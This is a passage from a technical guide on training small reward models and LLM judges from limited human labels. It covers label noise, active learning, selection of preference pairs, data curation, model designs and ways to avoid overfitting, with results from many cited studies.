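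If a share e of two-way labels is wrong at random, n labels carry roughly as much information as n(1 − 2e)² correct ones. A label from someone who is right 70% of the time is worth 0.16 of a correct label, and one from someone who is right 95% of the time is worth 0.81, about five times as much. The formula applies only to random errors. If the crowd workers all misread the policy in the same way, training the judge on more of their labels will only reinforce the misreading.

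Industry practice has also moved towards data quality. *The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices* (2024), a study of Google employees who work with text data, found that these employees now supplement "golden" datasets labelled by humans with "silver" ones labelled by models. For the most demanding uses, they have "super-golden" datasets, which experts build and check.

Raters who use language models may get more answers right, but they may also copy the models' mistakes. The AAPOR course gives the example of a form on which an AI has read a company's 2020 emissions as 523, while the table beside it shows 533. The rater only has to confirm or correct the number. The course cites a 2026 experiment by Beck and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency of a suggested answer to sway the person checking it. Asking raters for their own verdict before showing them the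 model's should reduce the problem.

That bias makes some of Liu and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They used several methods to relabel pairs that people had already labelled under the full protocol. People without language models reproduced 81% of the labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Language models alone reproduced 75% and 63%, but with human guidance and similar human-labelled pairs, they reproduced 93% and 84%. Because the people who made the original labels had used language models, the comparison favours methods that use them, and the lead of the combined method may partly reflect this.

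Before paying for the whole set, a team can have three raters label the same 50 to 100 items, then read through the disagreements. If the raters interpreted the standard differently, rewriting it should help. If they interpreted it the same way and still disagree, they probably have different tastes, which rewriting won't remove. Even experts can start out close to guessing, as the safety researchers in TASTE did before they discussed the proposals.

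### What to do with disagreements

A team can resolve a disagreement by majority vote or discussion, discard the item, or keep the conflicting labels.

When unlabelled items are plentiful, it is usually better to label more training items once than to label fewer items several times. Suppose that raters are right 80% of the time and the budget is 900 labels. The team can label 900 items once, or label 300 items three times each and take the majority vote, which will be right on about 90% of them. By the formula above, the 900 single labels are worth about 324 perfect ones, and the 300 majority labels about 188. For testing, repeated labels are worth the money, because a perfect judge would score only 80% against single labels.

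Liu and colleagues chose to discard any pair their annotators couldn't decide on, and the annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs. In some pairs, both answers merely asked the user to clarify the question, in slightly different words. Dropping these loses little, but a judge trained only on clear cases never learns how people decide close ones. If developers filter the test set in the same way, the judge's test score won't reflect that weakness.

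Keeping disagreement between raters means recording, for example, that two of three preferred answer A, and training the judge to predict that proportion. This preserves real differences of opinion but needs several labels per item. Training on conflicting single labels is riskier. In early trials, Liu and colleagues found that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting, but they left this result out of their main findings because they considered it too little studied.

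### Selecting items near the boundary

A random sample contains many items that the model already gets right. Active learning tries to avoid wasting labels on them by using the current model to choose which items people label next. It usually chooses items near the boundary between two classes, where the model's predictions are least certain.

In August 2025, Google Research published a study of this approach under the title *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. The task was to find advertisements that break safety rules, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of the ads in live traffic. Summaries by two bloggers, joejoe1313 (2025) and badmonster, cover the method and the main results. It works as follows:

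1. A language model that has only a prompt, with few or no examples, labels a large pool of ads as clickbait or benign.
2. A program groups similar ads into clusters, treating the "clickbait" and "benign" ads separately. Some clickbait clusters overlap with benign ones, which suggests that the model has trouble telling those ads apart.
3. From the overlapping clusters, the program picks ads that are close neighbours but have opposite labels, and sends them to experts.
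4. Some of the experts' labels serve to measure how well the model agrees with them. The rest serve to fine-tune it.
5. The fine-tuned model labels the pool again, and the cycle repeats until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The researchers compared this method with fine-tuning the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels. The new method used only about 250 to 450 expert labels over five or six rounds. A model with 3.25 billion parameters trained this way had 55% to 65% higher agreement with the experts than the same model trained on the crowd labels. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, agreement was about the same under both methods, but the new method used far fewer labels.

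Those percentages are relative, so a kappa of 0.30, for example, would rise to between 0.47 and 0.50, well short of good agreement. The experiment cut the number of labels from 100,000 to between 250 and 450, a reduction of about 220 to 400 times. The "10,000x" in the title is instead the largest reduction that Google reports for its production systems.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from choosing better items, because the quality of the labels also changed. Separating the two effects would take two more conditions, one in which experts label random ads and one in which crowd workers label the ads near the boundary. Random errors by the crowd can't be the whole explanation, because by the formula above, 100,000 crowd labels would be worth as few as 450 perfect ones only if the workers were right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Consistent errors, the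 shortage of clickbait in ordinary samples and the diminishing value of extra labels probably all contributed. A comparison with a few thousand crowd labels would show how many of the 100,000 were unnecessary.

Google also found that expert labels needed a kappa above 0.8 to outperform the crowd labels reliably. With two equally common classes, a kappa of 0.8 means agreeing on 90% of items, which requires two independent raters to each be right about 95% of the time. Experts applying a written policy can sometimes agree this often. MT-Bench raters agreed 81% of the time on clear preferences, which would be a kappa of about 0.62 if both labels were equally common. The method may therefore work less well for preferences than for policy violations.

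Boundary selection can also miss some of the first model's mistakes. If the model confidently labels a new kind of clickbait as benign, those ads may be far from any cluster it labels as clickbait, and the experts will never see them. Adding some random items to each round gives the team a chance of finding these mistakes.

According to thenote.app's summary of the study, models need retraining when safety policies change. Relabelling 400 ads after a policy change is manageable, but relabelling 100,000 could take longer than the new policy lasts.

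### Which preference pairs are worth training on

With preference pairs, the equivalent of a boundary item is a pair of answers that are hard to choose between. Researchers disagree about whether such pairs help. Most of their evidence comes from models trained to write answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answers and less likely to write the rejected ones.

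DPO provides a convenient measure of difficulty, the implicit reward gap, which is how much more training has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. A large positive gap means the trained model easily distinguishes the two answers. A gap near zero means it hardly distinguishes them, and a negative gap means it favours the rejected answer.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that the hardest pairs can be too difficult for small models. They measured difficulty by training models on half of a dataset and computing the loss on the other half. The loss is high when a model scores the preferred answer only slightly above the rejected one, or below it. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters all did better when trained without the hardest 40% or 50% of pairs. The order in which the models saw the pairs made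 little difference.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 7,000 pairs, sorted from easy to hard. Performance peaked after the easiest 64% of pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model and after 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. This suggests that a small model may benefit from only about 4,500 of the pairs, although the peaks come from curves fitted to noisy scores, and the answers were scored by a reward model rather than by people.

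One explanation is that the hard pairs have wrong labels. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't help. So most of those labels probably weren't wrong, but a substantial minority could have been. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would make 70% wrong.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, measured by a separate model already trained on preferences. Reward models and text-generating models trained on this tenth beat those trained on all the data in more than 67.5% of comparisons. The four datasets included one with human labels.

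Qi and colleagues explain that a pair with a small gap causes a larger adjustment during training, so the model learns more from it. Pairs with a negative gap cause even larger adjustments, but wrong labels tend to be concentrated among them, and a large adjustment from a wrong label moves the model in the wrong direction. Qi and colleagues rank the most negative gaps first, so their method favours the kind of pair that Gao and colleagues remove.

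The studies used different models to measure difficulty, which may matter a good deal. Qi and colleagues treat a good selection as good for any model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a pair which helps one model can harm another. They estimated the influence of each training pair on a separate set of validation pairs:

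influence ≈ g_validation · g_pair

Each g is a gradient, a list of how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. The product is high when learning from the training pair would also reduce the loss on the validation pairs.

The researchers divided 5,000 pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training two models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, on each group. Training on the middle group steadily improved the models' ability to recognise preferred answers in a separate test. Low-influence pairs made the models worse at this. High-influence pairs helped at first, but then the models overfitted, improving on a narrow set of pairs at the expense of others.

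Calculating influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues developed a substitute that took five minutes. They used it to choose 64% of the training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's in 84% of comparisons, against 78% after training on all the pairs and 75% after training on a random 64% of them. Training on only the pairs left out of the selection still gave a 64% win rate, so many of those pairs were less useful but not harmful.

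The best selection of pairs varied between models and overlapped more within a model family than across families. This supports choosing pairs for each model, although the claim that some pairs do harm is based mainly on the influence estimates. The variation is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learn pairs in much the same order. Mostly the same pairs may be hard for different models, even if some models can use more of them than others.

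Discarding hard pairs may be unnecessary if the training handles them differently. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) confirms that pairs with similar scores slow training and weaken the result under ordinary DPO. But it argues that these pairs still contain useful information, and cites earlier work in which removing them hurt performance on trustworthiness tests.

These methods do little to reduce the cost of labelling, because they can rank a pair only after someone has labelled it. The size of the gap, ignoring its sign, could help choose unlabelled pairs, but that is a different method from the ones tested. Much of the evidence also comes from UltraFeedback, which was labelled by a language model. A team with 1,000 human labels can cheaply train its judge once on all the pairs and once without the hardest third, then compare the two on held-out human labels.

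### Using human labels to clean a larger set

A modest human-labelled set can also help correct a much larger set of unreliable labels, which was the main purpose of Skywork-Reward-V2. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, most with answers written by language models, and developed a two-stage process to decide which labels to trust.

During the first stage, the dataset grew from 80,000 pairs to about a million over eight rounds. People verified some of the pairs (the "gold" set), and language models labelled others (the "silver" set). In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. They then looked for unverified pairs similar to those the model got wrong.

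The number of similar pairs, k, depended on p, the probability the reward model gave to the correct choice. If p was 0.5 or less, k was 8. Otherwise it was 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a correct choice made with 90% confidence added only one pair. Several language models, given similar gold pairs as examples in the prompt, voted on the labels for the new pairs. This is a form of active learning in which human labels guide the selection of new pairs and serve as examples for labelling them.

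The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained another reward model, the gold model, on the human-verified pairs alone. They kept a pair from the remaining public data if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best first-stage model or the language models. The final set contained 26 million pairs.

In a test on an earlier version of the collection, a model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than one trained on the starting set alone. The researchers also ran the eight rounds of the first stage with and without human guidance. The average score was 72.2 for the unfiltered data, 74.2 when language models and a reward model did all the filtering, and 79.0 with human guidance.

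The process could also repair wrong labels. Adding the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's score from 85.8 to 88.6. People who checked a sample of the reversed labels agreed with 92% of them. Gao and colleagues gained nothing from reversing labels because they reversed every hard pair, whereas this process used human-verified examples to separate mislabelled pairs from those that were merely difficult.

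The researchers trained eight reward models from small Qwen3 and Llama models. The table compares seven of them with INF-ORM, the best earlier open reward model, and with GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024 that was given only a prompt. The human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The last column shows results on the researchers' own test.

| Judge | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | Accuracy on human votes | Agreement with people in the researchers' test |
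|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, from Qwen3 | 0.6B | 70.9 | 65.3% | – |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 | 1.7B | 75.2 | 67.6% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 | 4B | 77.8 | 69.5% | 75.6% |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 | 8B | 79.3 | 70.6% | – |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.2 | 1B | 72.3 | 66.6% | – |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.2 | 3B | 77.1 | 69.1% | – |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 | 8B | 85.8 | 77.3% | 81.2% |
| INF-ORM | 70B | 73.8 | 64.2% | – |
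| GPT-4o | not public | 70.4 | 67.7% | 74.3% |

The model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2, compared with 73.8 for a model about forty times its size. It scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks but clearly lower on the two versions of RewardBench. This is strong evidence that better data can make up for fewer parameters in a trained judge. But the average overstates how well the small model matches people, since most of the benchmarks don't use direct human preferences. It only matched GPT-4o on human votes, and was three points behind in the researchers' own test.

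The starting model matters too. The two 8-billion-parameter judges in the table learned from the same 26 million pairs, yet the one built on Llama scored 6.5 points higher. Overlap between the training and test data could inflate all these scores, so the researchers removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark request. A later, broader check found no further overlap.

The 26 million curated pairs are 2,600 times the upper limit of 10,000 judgments considered here, and even the smallest portion that beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model contained about 290,000 pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months and together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Liu and colleagues report only that there were "fewer than 500K" human-verified pairs. Whether the same process would work with a few thousand gold labels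 is an open question.

Another of their experiments is more encouraging for small projects. They trained a separate judge on each of about 40 public datasets. The one trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena had a poor benchmark average of 61.7, but it was the best at predicting human votes, with 69.4%. A judge trained on 55,000 votes came second with 67.1%, while one trained on all the datasets together reached only 65.5%. The top two judges had an advantage because the test votes came from the same website as their training data. A team labelling its own data can get the same advantage by collecting judgments from the people it wants to match, on the kind of text the judge will see.

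## Training a small judge

Once a team has its labels, it must decide how much of the model to train and what the judge should output. The judge can give each answer a single number or write its scores or verdict as text, with or without reasons. The team can also leave the language model unchanged and fit a small statistical model to its outputs. The choice depends mainly on how many labels the team has, how many items need judging and whether anyone needs to read the judge's reasons.

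### Reward models

A reward model takes a request and one answer and outputs a score. To build one, a developer replaces a language model's next-word prediction layer with a single row of weights, about 4,000 in a typical 8-billion-parameter model. These weights turn the model's internal state at the end of the answer into the score.

People label pairs, so the developer needs a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is:

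P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The training loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the judge gives to the answer people preferred. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a 69% probability that people prefer A. The loss is 0.37 if they did, and 1.17 if they preferred B. A judge that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way. Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of loss to train models that write answers.

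Training changes the parameters to reduce this loss. The size of the gradient on each score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the preferred answer, so in the example it is 0.31 if people preferred A and 0.69 if they preferred B. A mistaken B label would therefore push the model more than twice as hard as the correct label. A pair that the model already orders correctly, with a gap of 4, has a value of only 0.02 and barely changes the model.

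The loss can also handle split votes. If two of three raters preferred A, the developer adds two-thirds of the loss for A to one-third of the loss for B. The total is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is 67%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.69. For a tie, the developer adds half of each loss.

Training uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so training never compares a poem with a tax calculation, and a score of 1.2 could mean a good poem but a mediocre calculation. A reward model is therefore suitable for choosing among answers to one request, but a rule such as "publish anything above 1.0" needs further labels to set the threshold.

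Reward models are fast, and the order of the answers can't affect them because they score each answer separately. Ranking 16 answers takes 16 readings, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that reward models with 8 billion parameters take less than a tenth of a second per task. Its own Bradley-Terry model of that size scored 71.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can spot subtle errors despite differences in length and formatting. It scored 82.9% on the easy pairs but only 56.6% on the hard ones, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

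### Judges that write their verdicts

A text-writing judge keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and learns to write a verdict such as "A", or a pair of scores, perhaps with an explanation. The developer trains it to predict each next word in example judgments. It can follow a rubric in its prompt, and people can read any explanation it writes.

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained an early example, JudgeLM, a family of judges with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. They gathered answers from 11 language models and had GPT-4 score them in pairs and explain its scores. About 100,000 judgments cost $4,000, or four cents each, less than half the lowest estimate of the cost per human label in Skywork-Reward-V2.

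Machine labels have since become much cheaper. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) paid about $2.43 for 3,766 verdicts from GPT-4o, less than a tenth of a cent each. These were only yes-or-no verdicts, without explanations.

A judge trained on GPT-4's labels learns GPT-4's preferences, including any that people don't share. On a test set with human labels, JudgeLM's 7-billion-parameter version agreed with people on 65.1% of items, while GPT-4 agreed with them on 66.5%. The 33-billion version reached 75.2%, so a judge can agree with people more often than the model that labeled its training data. The study didn't train a judge on human labels for comparison, so its results don't show how many machine labels it takes to replace one human label.

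The order of the answers had a large effect on the judge's verdicts. After training on 3,500 examples, the 7-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict on 73.5% of pairs when the answers changed places. When its verdict did change, it favoured the first answer about three times as often as the second. Zhu and colleagues then added a copy of each training example with the answers and their scores swapped. Consistency rose to 78.9%, while agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Swapping needs no extra labels, so it is worth doing, but it left much of the order bias in place.

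More training data helped too. With 100,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4 on 83.7% of pairs, slightly below the 85.4% that the 33-billion-parameter judge reached with only 3,500 examples.

JudgeLM writes its scores before its reasons, so a user can stop it after the scores. On one graphics card, judging 5,000 pairs took 24 minutes without reasons and 6 hours 40 minutes with them. Training the judge to write its reasons first left agreement almost unchanged, at 75.5%, and raised consistency by about one point. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter judge, prompted but not trained for the task, agreed with people more when it gave the score first. This also cut its output from about 150 tokens (pieces of text) to 10.

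JudgeLM learned to imitate explanations rather than to reason towards the right verdict. Newer judges are trained to reason this way with reinforcement learning. The model writes several chains of reasoning about the same pair of responses, and training makes the chains that end in the correct verdict more likely.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to judge with or without reasoning first. They first trained each model on 20,000 preference pairs to answer "A" or "B" immediately, using a version of the Bradley-Terry loss. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason before answering, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an unreadable one. The table compares the results with those of a Skywork reward model that also started from Qwen3 but was trained on 26 million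 curated pairs.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, immediate verdict | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| 4B, reasoning first | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| 8B, immediate verdict | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| 8B, reasoning first | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Skywork 8B reward model | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

Reasoning improved the 8-billion-parameter judge by 6.6 points on average, while doubling the size of a judge that didn't reason added only 0.7. With reasoning, a judge trained on 20,000 pairs also matched one trained on over a thousand times as many. However, many items in these benchmarks have a correct answer, so reasoning may help less on matters of taste.

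Reasoning also makes the judge much slower. The 8-billion-parameter judge took 27 seconds per pair with reasoning and 0.12 seconds without. Judging 5,000 pairs one at a time would take about 38 hours with reasoning and 10 minutes without, though processing many pairs at once would shorten both. The reinforcement learning ran on four A100s, which are expensive data-centre graphics cards.

Wu and colleagues therefore built a hybrid that reasons only when its immediate verdict is uncertain. It answered 39% of items immediately but still reasoned about 96% of the items where reasoning could correct an error. Its average score was 84.3, but it reduced the time by only 27% because it still reasoned about most items. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected a wrong immediate verdict on 26% of pairs but made a right one wrong on 18%.

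Small reasoning judges have a mixed record elsewhere. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that JudgeLRM-7B, with an average score of 64.3, trailed even the weaker reward models, although the paper's own 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge beat GPT-4o. The training recipe seems to matter a lot. When Wu and colleagues skipped the first training stage for their 4-billion-parameter judge, its JudgeBench score fell from 69.4 to 55.1, partly because it often failed to reach a definite verdict.

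### Statistical layers on a frozen model

With only a few hundred labels, a team can leave the language model's parameters unchanged and fit a small statistical model on top. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model score each answer on 13 features, such as helpfulness, factuality and readability, and added the answer's length as a fourteenth. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted which answer people preferred. They made these predictions with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the weighted sum of each answer's features as its score.

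One request in the data asked what a person can create with Java programming. One answer was a sentence about computer applications and the other was "Robots". GPT-3.5 scored the longer answer 0.70 standard deviations higher on helpfulness, 0.99 higher on detail and 2.26 higher on factuality. The weights on these features were 0.246, 0.235 and 0.187, so together they put the longer answer ahead by 0.83, which corresponds to a 70% chance that people prefer it. Factuality accounts for half of that lead, and anyone can check whether the factuality scores were sensible.

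This method needs the fewest labels because it estimates only a few weights. Fitting k weights to n independent labels typically adds about k/(2n) to the loss on new items, compared with the best possible weights. For 14 weights and 500 labels, that is 0.014, which is small compared with the 0.69 loss from guessing. The language model can already recognise a readable answer, for example, so the labels are needed only to estimate how much weight to give readability.

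Go and colleagues tested this by training two judges on separate samples of the same data and comparing their scores. The feature-based judges' scores agreed closely once each judge was trained on more than 500 examples. Scores from ordinary reward models differed much more, especially when data was scarce. When two scores differ, at least one must be wrong, but two matching scores can also both be wrong.

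The researchers then used the judges to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model. Anthropic's Claude 2 rated the feature-based judge's pick above a random answer 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a reward model built on the same 3-billion-parameter model. On a second dataset the figures were 58% and 56%, too close to show which judge was better. No people took part in this comparison, so it is only indirect evidence that the feature-based judge matches human judgment better.

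The statistical layer can only reweight the features that the frozen model measures. If raters care about humour and none of the features captures it, more labels won't help. The method also takes 13 requests per answer, although a small model on a dedicated graphics card can handle them cheaply.

Even a single weight can make a large difference. In *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B rated the toxicity of texts with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.54 against the human scores, far worse than chance. It had partly used the scale backwards, and reversing its scores raised alpha to 0.39. A team should check for errors like this before training a judge.

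The features can also come from several judges. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) prompted ten judges with different rubrics, such as truthfulness, clarity and creativity, and used 2,000 examples to learn how to combine the scores. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the target scores that the prediction explains.

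The best single judge had an R² of 0.353, and the plain average of all ten had 0.498. A simple linear correction reached 0.544. An additive model, which fits a separate curve to each judge's scores, reached 0.575, and a small neural network reached 0.578. The linear correction therefore achieved more than half of either model's improvement over the plain average.

Learned weights were also more robust. When the researchers distorted the judges' scales, for example by making the scores too generous, the plain average lost up to 40% of its R², while the learned combinations stayed fairly steady. However, the "human" scores came from a large language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The experiment therefore shows how to combine judges, but not how well the combination would match real people.

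A probe is a simple linear classifier trained to predict a verdict from a language model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a text. Xie and colleagues used probes to predict whether an answer to a science question met one criterion of a rubric. They compared three ways of getting a verdict from the same frozen Qwen3 models: having the model write it, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and training a probe. The table shows the macro-F1 scores for each method.

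| Model size | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 41.3 | 43.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.7B | 44.3 | 44.9 | 83.5 |
| 4B | 49.6 | 73.8 | 85.1 |
| 8B | 60.9 | 75.6 | 86.4 |

A probe on the smallest model beat the written verdicts of a model 13 times its size. The probes had an advantage because only they were trained on labels, but even after fine-tuning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts scored 70.8, still below the probe. That comparison may understate the benefit of fine-tuning, because the model was trained on whole rubrics and then tested on one criterion at a time. On the researchers' other dataset, the same model's written verdicts scored 90.2% after fine-tuning, while its probe scored 87.5%.

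The probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 80.5 after training on 100 questions and 83.4 after 1,000. But each question came with two answers and seven or eight criteria, so 100 questions provided about 1,500 labels. GPT-4o produced those labels, and human labels would probably be noisier. The researchers checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on their other dataset by hand and agreed with 91% of them, weighted by importance.

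A probe of this kind has about 2,000 weights, so it needs more labels than a model that uses 14 features, and a penalty that keeps the weights small. It is also less reliable on unfamiliar text. The same probe fell to 74.1 on answers from two other language models, still far above the 39.4 for written verdicts.

### Avoiding overfitting on a few hundred examples

A model with billions of parameters can memorise 500 judgments, including their mistakes, and then do badly on new items. Several precautions reduce this risk, and most teams combine them.

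Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added weights. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with:

W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. This restricts how much the model can change, but applying LoRA to every such matrix in an 8-billion-parameter model still adds around 20 million trainable weights, easily enough to memorise 500 examples.

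Reducing numerical precision lowers the memory needed for this kind of training. Storing 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Because LoRA doesn't change these parameters, the developer can keep them at 4 bits and train only the added weights at higher precision. The model then fits on an ordinary graphics card, whereas training every parameter the usual way takes more than 100 gigabytes. Lower precision does little to prevent overfitting, however.

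*XQDT* (2026), which trains small models to check whether a text matches the data it describes, gives typical settings. For models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, it uses LoRA with a rank of 8. It also uses dropout, randomly switching off 5% of the inputs to the added weights at each step so that the model can't rely on any one of them. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, ranges from 0.0001 for the smallest models to 0.00003 for those with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

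With early stopping, training ends once two complete passes through the data bring no improvement on validation items, which the team takes from the training data and never from the final test set. Loss on these items is a better measure than accuracy. With 100 validation pairs, one changed verdict moves accuracy by a full point, while loss also reflects small changes in confidence. If the team can't spare 100 pairs, it can divide the training data into five parts and use each in turn as the validation set. Go and colleagues used this method to set the penalty on their feature weights.

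Varying the input format during training also helps. Zhu and colleagues trained one judge without reference answers (model solutions to the question) and then tested it with them. Its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 75.9% to 73.1%, even though the references contained useful information. A judge trained with references agreed with GPT-4 on 80.2% of pairs when it had them. Training on a mixture of both formats gave 76.9% agreement without references and 80.4% with them, so mixing did not reduce agreement in either format.

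The same reasoning supports rewording the instructions from one training example to the next and shuffling the order of the answers and rubric criteria. This makes the judge less likely to base its verdicts on a particular phrase or position. Five versions of 200 pairs still provide only 200 human labels, and the team must keep all versions of a pair in the same split of the data.

*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models with 400 million parameters using DoRA, a variant of LoRA, and kept the early layers frozen. The models were competitive with models more than 175 times their size on reasoning and safety, but performed poorly on ordinary conversation. The paper suggests that DoRA brings out abilities the model already has, which would explain why training so few weights is enough.

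LoRA doesn't suit every task. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), training all the parameters beat LoRA at every rank tested, and raising the rank made the results worse. Those models were learning multi-step procedures such as booking travel, which probably requires a larger change to the model than learning to judge a text.

Another option, between LoRA and a purely statistical layer, is to keep the judge frozen and train a small correction to its hidden state at one layer. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) trained this correction on individual people's ratings and tested it across 14 benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the distance between the judge's predicted spread of ratings and the human spread from 0.565 to 0.352, where 0 is a perfect match. The rank correlation with average human scores rose from 0.449 to 0.579. Fine-tuning with LoRA matched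 the human ratings more closely still, but it trained about 88 times as many weights. Keeping the judge frozen therefore reduces accuracy, though perhaps not by much when labels are scarce.

### Preference pretraining

A team can also train a judge on a large body of loosely related preferences before using its own labels. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained pretrained models on millions of preference pairs drawn from Stack Exchange and Reddit votes and from Wikipedia edits that reversed vandalism. They then fine-tuned the models on much smaller sets and tested them on seven datasets, including human choices between summaries, common-sense questions and moral judgments.

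With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models larger than about a billion parameters but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. This is consistent with forum votes teaching general signs of quality that a model could otherwise learn from enough fine-tuning pairs.

Askell and colleagues also got better results when they replaced each ranked pair in the forum data with two simpler comparisons. If people preferred A to B, the model learned that "good" is a better label than "bad" for A, and that "bad" is a better label for B. This raised accuracy by about 5 points on average with 500 fine-tuning pairs, and by about 2 points with 5,000. This is probably because ranked pairs teach the model a detailed ranking of forum posts, which it has to unlearn when the new task ranks things differently.

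The billion-parameter threshold may be lower now, because current small models learn from far more text than those of 2021. WorldPM has since applied preference pretraining on a larger scale. A team can now skip this stage by fine-tuning a public reward model, such as Skywork's, on its own labels.

For the 2021 paper, the researchers also wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant. They found that prompting can work better than fine-tuning on the same text when there is very little data. Their example was a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list learns only that such lists are common.

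That result concerns fine-tuning a model to imitate examples. The paper mainly compared preference training with imitation. Training on both the better and the worse answer clearly beat imitating the better one when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. The two methods did about equally well when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. The paper didn't compare a prompted judge and a preference-trained judge given the same few hundred labels, so its results don't show which is better at that scale.

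It does suggest that small models gain less from a long prompt. The sample conversations lowered the smaller models' scores on programming tests but raised those of the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models. A small judge with a few hundred labels may therefore do better with a short prompt and a statistical layer than with a prompt containing dozens of worked examples.

### Choosing a design

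The label counts below are rough guides based on these experiments and exclude the labels set aside for testing. The hardware listed is what training requires, assuming the reward model and the text-writing judge without reasoning use LoRA and 4-bit storage.

| Labels for training | Hardware | Purpose | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | No graphics card if a hosted model does the judging | A first version, or a correction to an existing judge's scale | Prompted judge with one or two fitted weights |
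| 200 to 1,000 | The same | Judgments that people can break down into named qualities | Logistic regression on 5 to 15 feature scores |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | One small graphics card | Large numbers of yes-or-no checks against written criteria | Probe on a frozen model of 1 to 4 billion parameters |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | One graphics card with 24 gigabytes | Ranking many answers to the same request, or training a writer | Reward model, starting from a public one |
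| 1,000 to 10,000 | One graphics card with 24 gigabytes | Scores on a written scale, with optional explanations | Text-writing judge that gives its scores first |
| 20,000 or more, some of them from machines | Several data-centre graphics cards | Mathematics, code and factual claims, where a slow verdict is acceptable | Reasoning judge trained with reinforcement learning |

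## How many judgments and how many parameters are needed

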